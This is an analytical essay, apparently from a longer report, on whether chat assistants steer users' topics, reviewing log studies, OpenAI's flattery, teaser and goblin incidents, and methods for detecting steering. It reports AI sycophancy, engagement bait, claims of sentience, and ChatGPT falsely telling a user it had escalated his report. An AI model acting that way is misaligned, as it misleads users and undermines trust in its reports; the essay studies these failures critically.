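To study who was directing the conversations, Karnam and colleagues paired each ChatGPT reply with the user's next message. GPT-4o then judged whether each pair supported or contradicted the statement that the user had accepted a follow-up ChatGPT proposed or had given information it asked for. A pair that supported the statement counted as the user following a suggestion, one that contradicted it counted as the user not following a suggestion, and one that did neither counted as ChatGPT making no suggestion.

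| Label | Example | Share of turns | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion followed | ChatGPT offers a chart and the user says yes | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Suggestion not followed | ChatGPT offers a chart and the user asks about something else | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| No suggestion | ChatGPT gives the formula and stops | 57.1% | 39.7% |

A single followed suggestion puts a whole conversation in the first row, whatever happens in the rest of it.

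The paper counts all these model-initiated suggestions as steering, even purely helpful ones. The count also misses some real steering, since an assistant can change the subject mid-reply or change only its tone.

By these figures, users followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. The true rate is probably lower, because the method works by labeling the user's next message. It misses anyone who reads an offer of a chart and then closes the window, and the researchers had to leave out conversations with only one turn.

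### The rise after GPT-4o

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one of the assistant's suggestions in about 11% of conversations. That share later rose to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues label their chart of this trend as a share of turns, but it more likely shows a share of conversations, because the overall figure for turns is 18.3%.

Longer conversations could account for some of the rise. If a user follows a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, independently each time, the chance that a conversation of $n$ turns contains at least one is

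$$1 - (1 - 0.183)^n$$

This is 33% for two turns and 70% for six, although the assistant behaves the same way in both. But exchanges without a suggestion also became less common after GPT-4o, so ChatGPT was probably making more suggestions.

Conversations with suggestions became longer, measured in turns, especially after GPT-4o, and Karnam and colleagues take this to mean that successful steering encourages longer interactions. It may, but a longer conversation also has more opportunities to include a followed suggestion, so length and followed suggestions would be correlated even if suggestions had no effect. A fairer test would compare conversations that had reached the same turn, with and without a suggestion in the latest reply, and count the turns that followed.

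The labels are only moderately accurate. Two researchers labelled 262 turns by hand, a third settled their disagreements, and GPT-4o matched the final labels 75% of the time. Labelling every turn "no suggestion" would have been right about 57% of the time if the sample resembled the whole collection. The two researchers agreed well on this label, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the research team suggests that the labelling was almost as hard for people as for GPT-4o.

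Labelling errors have a greater effect on the figures for whole conversations. If GPT-4o wrongly found a followed suggestion in 5% of turns, a 20-turn conversation would have a 64% chance of at least one such error. The figure of almost 50% is therefore quite uncertain. The rise is more trustworthy, because errors could produce it only if they became much more common or conversations became much longer.

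The logs don't show why ChatGPT began making more suggestions. OpenAI could have trained the model on examples that end with an offer, rewarded such endings or asked for them in the system prompt.

### Where the suggestions led

Karnam and colleagues do not report which topics the suggestions led to, and their topic labels couldn't show this because GPT-4o gave each conversation only one main topic. It would have labelled the spreadsheet conversation as either finance or mental health, without recording the move from one to the other.

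A smaller share of conversations on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 were about programming (down 52%) and mathematics (down 36%), and a larger share were about health (up 33%), mental health (up 19%) and role-play (up 186%). Steering toward personal subjects could produce this pattern, but so could programmers moving to other tools, since that would raise the shares of the remaining topics. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private matters as they got used to the assistant.

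The evidence of a change in register is better. GPT-4o also checked each message for language that treats or presents ChatGPT as human. The share of ChatGPT's messages with such language rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% at the end of the period, while the share of users' messages stayed between 20% and 30%. If users had been setting the tone, their share should have risen too. But the change was fairly mild. Across the whole collection, two-thirds of the flagged ChatGPT messages contained claims to personhood, a category that includes just writing "I", and only 9.3% contained relationship-building language, such as saying it was sorry for what the user was going through.

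Users followed suggestions most often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. They followed a suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, 34.4% where they treated it as an assistant and 25.3% where they treated it as an adviser. Karnam and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to follow the model in personal or emotional conversations. But role-play was the most common companion topic, at 43.3%, and role-play involves going along with the next turn of the story.

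People also disclosed personal data in about 60% of conversations where they followed a suggestion, compared with about 40% where they rejected one. Part of this difference comes from how following a suggestion is defined, because a user who tells ChatGPT their age when asked has both followed a suggestion and disclosed personal data.

### Nineteen delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, supplied by nineteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their relatives. Many of these users came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made impossible discoveries, such as a way to travel faster than light. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

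After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, including romantic interest, a claim that the chatbot is sentient, and a claim that the user's ideas have grand significance. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code applied to each message, with the three preceding messages as context. In a check of 560 labels, the model agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false positives. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, the raters rejected 30 of the 49 labels it had applied.

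Gemini classified 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2% as claiming or implying sentience. In one exchange, a user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea further and called it "a huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. It stayed on the user's subject but made it sound much more important, which a study of topics alone would miss.

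Other users' conversations also moved far from their original subjects. One asked for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and eventually planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay, asked the chatbot to play one of the characters, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. These cases resemble the spreadsheet example, but Moore and colleagues summarise each in a few sentences and don't make clear who proposed each change of subject, except that the screenwriter asked for the role-play.

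### Romance and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also tested which kinds of message came before long continuations. They used a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with others. In simplified form, it is

$$\log R_m = a + b\,C_m + c\,p_m + \varepsilon_m$$

$R_m$ is the number of messages remaining after message $m$. $C_m$ is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if it doesn't. $p_m$ is the message's position in the conversation, from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon_m$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. Because the equation uses a logarithm, a message with the code has $e^b$ times as many messages after it, on average, as one without the code at the same position.

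This ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it, and more than 1.5 for a chatbot's claim to be sentient. The regression can't show that romance keeps people talking, because it controls for each message's relative position in its conversation. A message halfway through a conversation of 400 messages has 200 after it, and one halfway through a conversation of 100 has 50, so comparing messages at the same position amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The result shows that romance is more common in long conversations, which would also be true if people became romantic only after hours of talking.

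Something else could also cause both. A lonely user with a free evening may talk for longer and be more affectionate, whatever the chatbot does. Differences between users matter a great deal in such a small group, since one person supplied 31% of the messages. The researchers widened their margins of error to allow for similarities among each person's messages, but this doesn't remove the effect of differences between people.

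Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it. Yet they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

In a second analysis, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did so, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The researchers also describe these figures as odds ratios, which would mean the probabilities rose by less than those multiples. For example, an odds ratio of 7.4 would raise a 10% chance to 45%.

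This is strong evidence that the chatbots reciprocated, but reciprocating means following the user's lead. The ratio also partly reflects the tendency of romantic messages to occur in romantic conversations, because the "usual" rate is calculated from all conversations, including those about physics. To show steering, the researchers would need to find the opposite sequence, in which the chatbot expresses romantic interest first and the user then reciprocates. They could look for it in the same data because they coded both sides' messages.

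### Who influenced whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the order of events in logs from the same 19 people. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every message that does so makes later ones more likely to do the same, and the effect fades with each turn. The model has separate estimates for the effect's initial strength and how quickly it fades. The table gives strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7.

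| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. Removing the chatbot's influence on users from the statistical model made it fit the logs much worse. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what a user will write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

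Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. For example, a user might watch a video about telepathy and then mention the subject neutrally. If the chatbot endorses telepathy at once and the user does so two messages later, the chatbot's endorsement came first, but the video may already have persuaded the user. Mehta and colleagues say that the best test would be an experiment that varies the chatbot's replies, but that inducing delusions in people would be unethical. That objection would not apply to a similar experiment on harmless changes of subject.

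The chatbot's largest influence was on its own later messages. This suggests how an assistant could keep returning to a subject without any reward for doing so. A language model continues the conversation it has been given, including its own earlier replies. If it has asked about someone's feelings once, it may ask again mainly because the first question is still in the text.

### The million-word conversation

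*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines one such case closely. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks let Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyse all of it.

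Adler ran the transcript through automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. These rates are alarming, but they would be easier to interpret alongside the rates for ordinary conversations, where an assistant also agrees with users most of the time.

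Agreement alone isn't steering, because the user still chooses the subject. But Brooks told OpenAI's support staff that ChatGPT had also urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other government bodies about security flaws, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. If ChatGPT proposed these ideas first, it helped turn a conversation about mathematics into one about saving the world.

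When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted several critical flags for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. These false claims resemble those in the booking experiment, where a model trained on simulated ratings learned to say that a failed booking had gone through. But ChatGPT could have learned to make such claims from its training text instead, which presumably includes many customer service agents promising to escalate complaints.

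Adler advises companies to gently encourage users to end long sessions and start new chats. This fits the finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones, since a new chat starts without them. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks.

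### Sycophancy by subject

People often donate chat logs because something went wrong, so the logs may not represent typical use. A company can avoid this problem by sampling its own traffic, as Anthropic did for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers began with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another Claude model then judged whether the assistant had been sycophantic, for instance by giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

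A study of Claude conversations found sycophancy in 9% of those where people asked for personal guidance, which made up about 6% of all conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. An assistant's manner can therefore vary a lot with the subject, even when the user has chosen it. The study did not examine whether Claude led people toward relationships or spirituality, or whether those subjects received better ratings.

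Anthropic suggests that relationship conversations are more sycophantic partly because users push back more. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback had the same effect everywhere, these differences would produce sycophancy rates of about 10.9% for relationships and 10.4% elsewhere. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel, or from pushback having a much stronger effect in relationship conversations.

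The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against Claude's constitution. Researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. To avoid sycophancy, the new models had to break with what appeared to be their own earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. The wider improvement may be another case of a trained habit spreading, though here the habit is a good one. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

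### What the samples leave out

None of these samples represents typical users. The study by Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and participants averaged about 460 conversations over nearly two years. They lived in the United States and four European countries, and only four participants were 65 or older. A problem that affects one user in ten thousand would probably not appear among 300 people. Moore and colleagues found such problems by looking for people who had been harmed, but they dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they have no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm.

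The samples also cover few assistants. All the conversations in the larger donation came from ChatGPT. In the delusion logs, GPT-4o wrote 81% of the messages that the researchers could trace to a specific model. Anthropic studied only Claude. The rise in suggestions may not have happened in other assistants. Meta's assistant, for example, asked fewer follow-up questions after training on heart reactions.

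The largest gap in these logs is reward data. A user's export contains the conversations, but not the scores a reward model would have given the replies or a record of which conversations the company used for training. It can, however, include the user's own ratings. Karnam and colleagues offered participants an extra dollar for the file listing the replies they had rated, but their paper does not analyse these ratings. Matching the ratings to topics would show whether these users approved more of replies on personal subjects, and the suggestion labels could then show whether ChatGPT tended to steer people toward those subjects. Only OpenAI could say whether it had trained on the ratings.

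## Three ChatGPT incidents and their causes

The company that trained an assistant can look up the rewards behind its habits, which donated logs don't show. OpenAI has done so for two habits that ChatGPT developed in 2025, flattering its users and mentioning goblins. When users complained in March 2026 that replies were ending with teasers, OpenAI announced a fix without giving a cause, and an outside researcher tried to find the cause.

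### Flattery from GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

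OpenAI examined its own update and had published two accounts by 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, OpenAI lists several changes it combined in the update, including fresher data, better use of memory and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

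An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 below a plain one. Adding the thumbs reward raises the flattering reply's score by 0.2, and another change to training raises it by 0.2 more. Either change alone leaves the plain reply ahead by 0.1, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

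User approval could have produced the flattery in two ways, as a reward during training and as a reason to choose which version to release. OpenAI built many candidates, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was because of positive signals from users who had tried it.

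The evidence that thumbs data contributed is good but indirect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI reviewed what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits what models learned from simulated thumbs up. OpenAI was more cautious in public, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Neither of its accounts includes a comparison of HH with a copy trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward mattered.

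The new reward is also unlikely to be the whole cause. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, something else must have affected GG. That may have been thumbs ratings used in some other way, since the shorter account describes training models on them as normal practice.

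Prolonging conversations, which the tone team complained about, is closer to steering than flattery is, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how often HH suggested a new topic or how often users followed.

OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the older version of ChatGPT the next day, which took about 24 hours. The edited prompt told ChatGPT to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", while the previous one had told it to match the user's vibe. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes closely, notes that OpenAI later ruled out the earlier instruction as the cause, though it had seemed an obvious possibility. OpenAI described the edit as a temporary workaround.

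The company also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. The effect of the last promise depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, since HH had done well on daily return visits. OpenAI still had commercial reasons to care about those visits. In October 2025, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

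Flattery remains common across the industry. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from six companies on chatty opening messages and found unrequested praise in 54% of the checks for it. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers selected messages that had already drawn unwanted social behaviour from older models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the second-lowest overall failure rate, but that rate combines flattery with eight other kinds of behaviour.

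### Teaser endings, March 2026

In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its replies with clickbait. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this "teaser-style phrasing" and give "You'll never believe…" as an example. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the 3 March announcement of a new model, contains milder cases. In one, after a long sample answer about the biggest signing of the baseball offseason, the model offers to explain why the offseason "felt quieter than expected despite huge implications".

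The behaviour predates that model. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by the journalist Lila Shroff, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last.

Unlike the offer of a chart, a teaser holds back something that could have gone in the reply. If three things are worth knowing about raking leaves, the assistant can list them. The tactic resembles the companion apps' hint at "one more thing". A teaser usually stays on the user's subject, so it tends to prolong the conversation past its natural end without changing the topic.

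The only systematic investigation came from outside the company. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* is a personal post by a researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" without a system prompt. This question often produced teasers in ChatGPT, but none appeared in 450 runs. If the models had produced teasers 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%. The researcher also tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on varied questions from a standard test set, and found no teasers in 864 replies, 492 of them from OpenAI's models.

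The researcher concluded that a change to ChatGPT's system prompt had probably caused the teasers, and that the models had not learned them through reinforcement learning. The timing supported this, because the teasers seemed to begin in several models at once and then stopped abruptly. ChatGPT still produced a teaser in response to the raking question on 16 March, but not on 17 March.

The researcher acknowledges weak points in the post. The post dates the start of the teasers by when people began complaining on Twitter, which the researcher calls pretty speculative. GPT-5-mini, which judged the replies, flagged three as teasers, but the researcher read them and overruled it. The researcher also allows that reinforcement learning might have left some hidden property that made it easy for an instruction to trigger the teasers by accident.

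The test results partly support that last possibility. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra related work in 70.6% of its replies and GPT-5.4 nano in 57.0%. The figure was 19.0% for GPT-5.3 and between 6% and 18% for the models from Google and Anthropic. The models made these offers without being instructed to, so they must have learned to do so at some stage of training. A line in a system prompt would then only have had to make the offers more enticing.

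Removing the system prompt also can't fully rule out reinforcement learning as a cause, because a model can learn a habit that appears only under the instructions it had during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to show a habit under one system prompt, then tested them under others. Depending on the training prompt, the habit either appeared under most of the other prompts or remained largely limited to the original. If OpenAI had rewarded teasers with ChatGPT's system prompt in place, the teasers might have disappeared whether the prompt was removed or only slightly edited. None of the outside runs included the prompt, so they don't show that adding it would have brought the teasers back.

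The trade publication MediaCat UK speculated about another way ChatGPT might have learned to end replies with hooks. People testing the model may have asked more follow-up questions when replies ended with one. OpenAI did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

OpenAI announced its fix on 16 March, as an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces teasers and improves the tone of follow-ups. It did not say whether it had edited the prompt or retrained the model. When OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt in January, it labelled the change a system prompt update, but the March entry has no such label. The March entry also covers only one model, while the outside researcher thought several had improved together. An instruction in the prompt is still the best explanation, because retraining several models would be unlikely to end the teasers overnight,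 but the evidence is weaker than zero teasers in 1,314 runs might suggest.

### Goblins, 2025 to 2026

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then checked the model for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mainly in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" in an answer seemed harmless. A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 led OpenAI to look for the cause.

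OpenAI first checked where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the system prompt for one of them, Nerdy, asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. These figures didn't establish the cause, because an instruction to be playful might by itself lead ChatGPT to mention goblins more often.

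The company then used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those with creature words against others for the same task. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the compared replies were for the same task, differences between users' questions can't explain the result. Training also compares replies to the same task, so this advantage would not cancel out the way a bonus for a whole topic does.

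The reward may have favoured playfulness in general, and goblins may just have happened to appear in the most playful replies. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, much as "galactic" came to dominate the short stories in the earlier experiment.

None of this explains why goblins also appeared for people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. The rates themselves could still be very different. Suppose goblins started in 1 in 100 Nerdy replies and 1 in 10,000 others. If both rates rose fivefold, goblins would still be 100 times as common with Nerdy, but people who had not chosen it would see them five times as often as before.

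OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's replies as training data then strengthened the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Engineers collect some of the model's replies as examples for later fine-tuning. The next model imitates those examples and can learn to mention goblins without receiving the original reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

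GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Reused data would produce this increase. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have affected it directly.

Zhao and colleagues provide independent evidence that such a habit can spread. They trained small models to mention goblins, among other habits, separately under each of 15 system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the goblin habit spread widely to other prompts. When it was a playful prompt, the model mentioned goblins an average of 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have a default persona that influences all their replies, and that a habit spreads further when training is close to that persona. Across 120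 trained models, covering goblins and three other habits, habits trained farther from the default persona tended to stay more confined to their training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

By this account, a distinctive personality like Nerdy should have limited the spread of goblin mentions better than a plain prompt would have, which fits their concentration in Nerdy responses. The experiment doesn't test the first part of OpenAI's explanation, because its models learned from examples that always mentioned goblins and were not rewarded for mentioning them.

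OpenAI's finding is still much firmer than its account of GPT-4o, because live traffic, scores for matched replies and changes during training all point to the same reward. The evidence is weakest on how goblin mentions spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt. Something else in the same training run could have raised mentions both with and without the prompt, and OpenAI does not report training a copy of the model without the reward to rule this out. It also does not report how much higher the creature replies scored, or how much of the increase came from reused data.

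OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to the model's Codex prompt. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

Zhao and colleagues tested a more general remedy, a KL penalty that preserves a chosen persona while the model learns something else. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. It could usefully supplement the ordinary KL penalty if it also works on large models.

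### Comparing the causes

The goblin case is the strongest evidence linking a reward to a favoured subject in a deployed assistant, but the goblins appeared as imagery in replies rather than as a new topic of conversation. If a reply says a goblin turned the numbers in a spreadsheet into text, the user is still working on their budget. The reward was also based on OpenAI's idea of a nerdy character, so the case can't show that users' reactions favour some topics over others.

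Users' reactions did supply a reward for GPT-4o, but the main result was a change of tone. OpenAI could not separate the effect of that reward from those of other changes it made at the same time.

The teasers were the most direct attempt to influence what users did next, but there is the least evidence that they were learned from reward. Even if an instruction caused them, OpenAI may have chosen it for its effect on engagement. The company has not said who wrote any such instruction or what it was meant to achieve.

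## How to detect steering in logs

OpenAI detected its models' frequent mentions of goblins by counting the word. A shift from spreadsheets to feelings is harder to count because no single word identifies it. An assistant can ask how someone has been, remark that deadlines are exhausting, or reply more tenderly. Researchers first need to record who changed the subject and what the topics were before and after. They can then check whether training on a reward changed the counts.

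### Labelling who raised what

The user's messages and the assistant's need separate labels for topic and register. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients talking to a medical chatbot, labels topics this way. For each of 1,192 turns, it records which of four clinical topics the patient discussed and which the AI discussed. If the assistant discusses a topic before the user does, the assistant may have begun a shift. A single label for a whole conversation, as in the large ChatGPT donation, can't show which side raised a topic first.

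A reply can also cover two topics, such as a formula followed by a question about someone's month, so some replies need a second label. When *Directional AI Advice* sorts patients' messages by intent, it adds a second label only if the message explicitly raises another subject. The same rule would help here, because without it any mention of a deadline might be labeled as talk about stress.

Existing methods for finding topic changes tend to look at the user's messages. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) describes the usual task as deciding whether the user's latest message changes the topic. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits donated histories into about 395,000 single-topic pieces, partly by checking whether consecutive user prompts share uncommon words. If the budget user wrote a long answer about a rough month, this method would probably start a new piece at that answer. The assistant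 question that prompted the answer would be at the end of the old piece, so the user would appear to have changed the subject. Researchers can still use such methods if they also read the assistant's reply before each boundary.

Deciding who began a shift is harder when the assistant only hints at a topic. If it writes "You sound exhausted" and the user then describes a rough month, both contributed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in 638 publicly shared conversations about tasks such as programming and writing. Its system, CoTrace, uses language models to trace each requirement of a task to the message that stated it and to earlier messages that may have prompted it. Models accounted for 11–26% of goal shaping, and contributed more to details than to overall aims. CoTrace was over 90% accurate in manual checks, though it may do worse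 on feelings than on programming requirements. A steering study could likewise categorize hinted shifts separately and report results with and without them.

### Counting shifts in both directions

The next step is to count the shifts from each topic to each other topic and divide by the number of turns spent on the starting topic. If only shifts into personal talk were counted, an assistant that constantly changed the subject in every direction would seem to favour it. Shifts out of a topic can alone be evidence of steering, as when a model changes the subject to avoid admitting that a booking failed. "End of conversation" should be one of the destinations, since an assistant trained on Meta's heart reward learned to say goodbye.

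In an invented example, an assistant starts 180 shifts to personal matters per 10,000 turns about tasks, and 40 shifts to tasks per 10,000 turns about personal matters. The corresponding rates for users are 90 and 150. Users' shifts are a useful baseline because they show where people take the conversation without being led. Compared with users, this assistant moves to personal matters twice as often and back to tasks about a quarter as often.

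When researchers measure uptake, they should count users who leave without answering as not following the assistant to the new topic, and check whether the conversation is still on that topic five or ten turns later. If a user gives a polite one-line answer and then writes "back to the budget", that counts as uptake, but the assistant has changed the topic only briefly.

To test whether the shifts favour reward-rich topics, researchers need an average reward $r_k$ for each topic $k$. They should calculate it from conversations in which the user chose the topic, and preferably compare the same people across topics, since those who discuss feelings may give more hearts whatever they discuss. If $A_{jk}$ is the assistant's rate of shifts from topic $j$ to topic $k$ and $U_{jk}$ is the users' rate, a simple model is

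$$\log \frac{A_{jk}}{U_{jk}} = a + b\,(r_k - r_j)$$

A positive $b$ means that the assistant moves toward higher-reward topics more than users do on their own. The number of topics limits this test much more than the number of turns. With two topics, almost any data will produce a nonzero slope. With five, a ranking unrelated to reward would still exactly match the reward ranking one time in 120.

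Different rewards predict different patterns of steering, so the pattern in the logs can help identify the reward. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 turns, tutoring 3.13, data analysis 1.39, and greetings and chitchat 1.05. An assistant that had learned to prolong conversations might therefore steer people from data analysis toward tutoring as readily as toward their feelings, while steering them toward small talk would do little to prolong the conversation. If the assistant steered people only toward their feelings, a reward for conversation length would explain the pattern poorly.

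A positive result includes some legitimate redirection, such as referrals to a crisis line. Human reviewers should read a random sample of the assistant's topic shifts and apply the earlier tests of whose aim each shift serves and how easily the user can decline it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company compares two versions of an assistant on 10,000 task turns each. These are replies to practical requests in conversations where nobody has yet mentioned anything personal. The old version opens personal talk in 1.0% of them, or 100 turns, and the new version in 1.8%, or 180. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error, using the combined rate of 1.4%:

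$$z = \frac{0.018 - 0.010}{\sqrt{0.014 \times 0.986 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)}} \approx 4.8$$

If the versions behaved alike, a difference this large in either direction would occur less than twice in a million comparisons. But this calculation assumes the 20,000 turns are independent, and turns from the same person are not. For example, someone who mentions being tired in every request will get many personal questions, while someone who pastes in error messages may get none.

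Suppose that 80 of the new version's 180 openings occurred in 400 turns with one talkative user. Everyone else had 100 openings in 9,600 turns, a rate of 1.04%, so for them almost nothing changed. A standard error that allows for this compares each user's openings, $S_i$, with the number expected from that user's turns, $N_i$, at the overall rate $\hat{p}$:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \hat{p} N_i)^2}{\left(\sum_i N_i\right)^2}$$

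At a rate of 1.8%, the talkative user would be expected to have about 7 openings, not 80. That gap alone produces a standard error of 0.73 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.8-point difference between the versions, so there is no longer any evidence of a general change.

The problem also arises without an extreme user. If each version had 200 users with 50 turns each, and the correlation between turns from the same user was 0.1, $z$ would fall from 4.8 to about 2.0.

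Companies that run A/B tests know this problem well. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that it arises when a test assigns users at random but measures a smaller unit, such as page views. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring the correlation within users makes results look more certain than they are. A/B testers usually correct for it with the delta method, and economists with cluster-robust standard errors. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) shows that the two methods are equivalent, so a company can use whichever its software supports.

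### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

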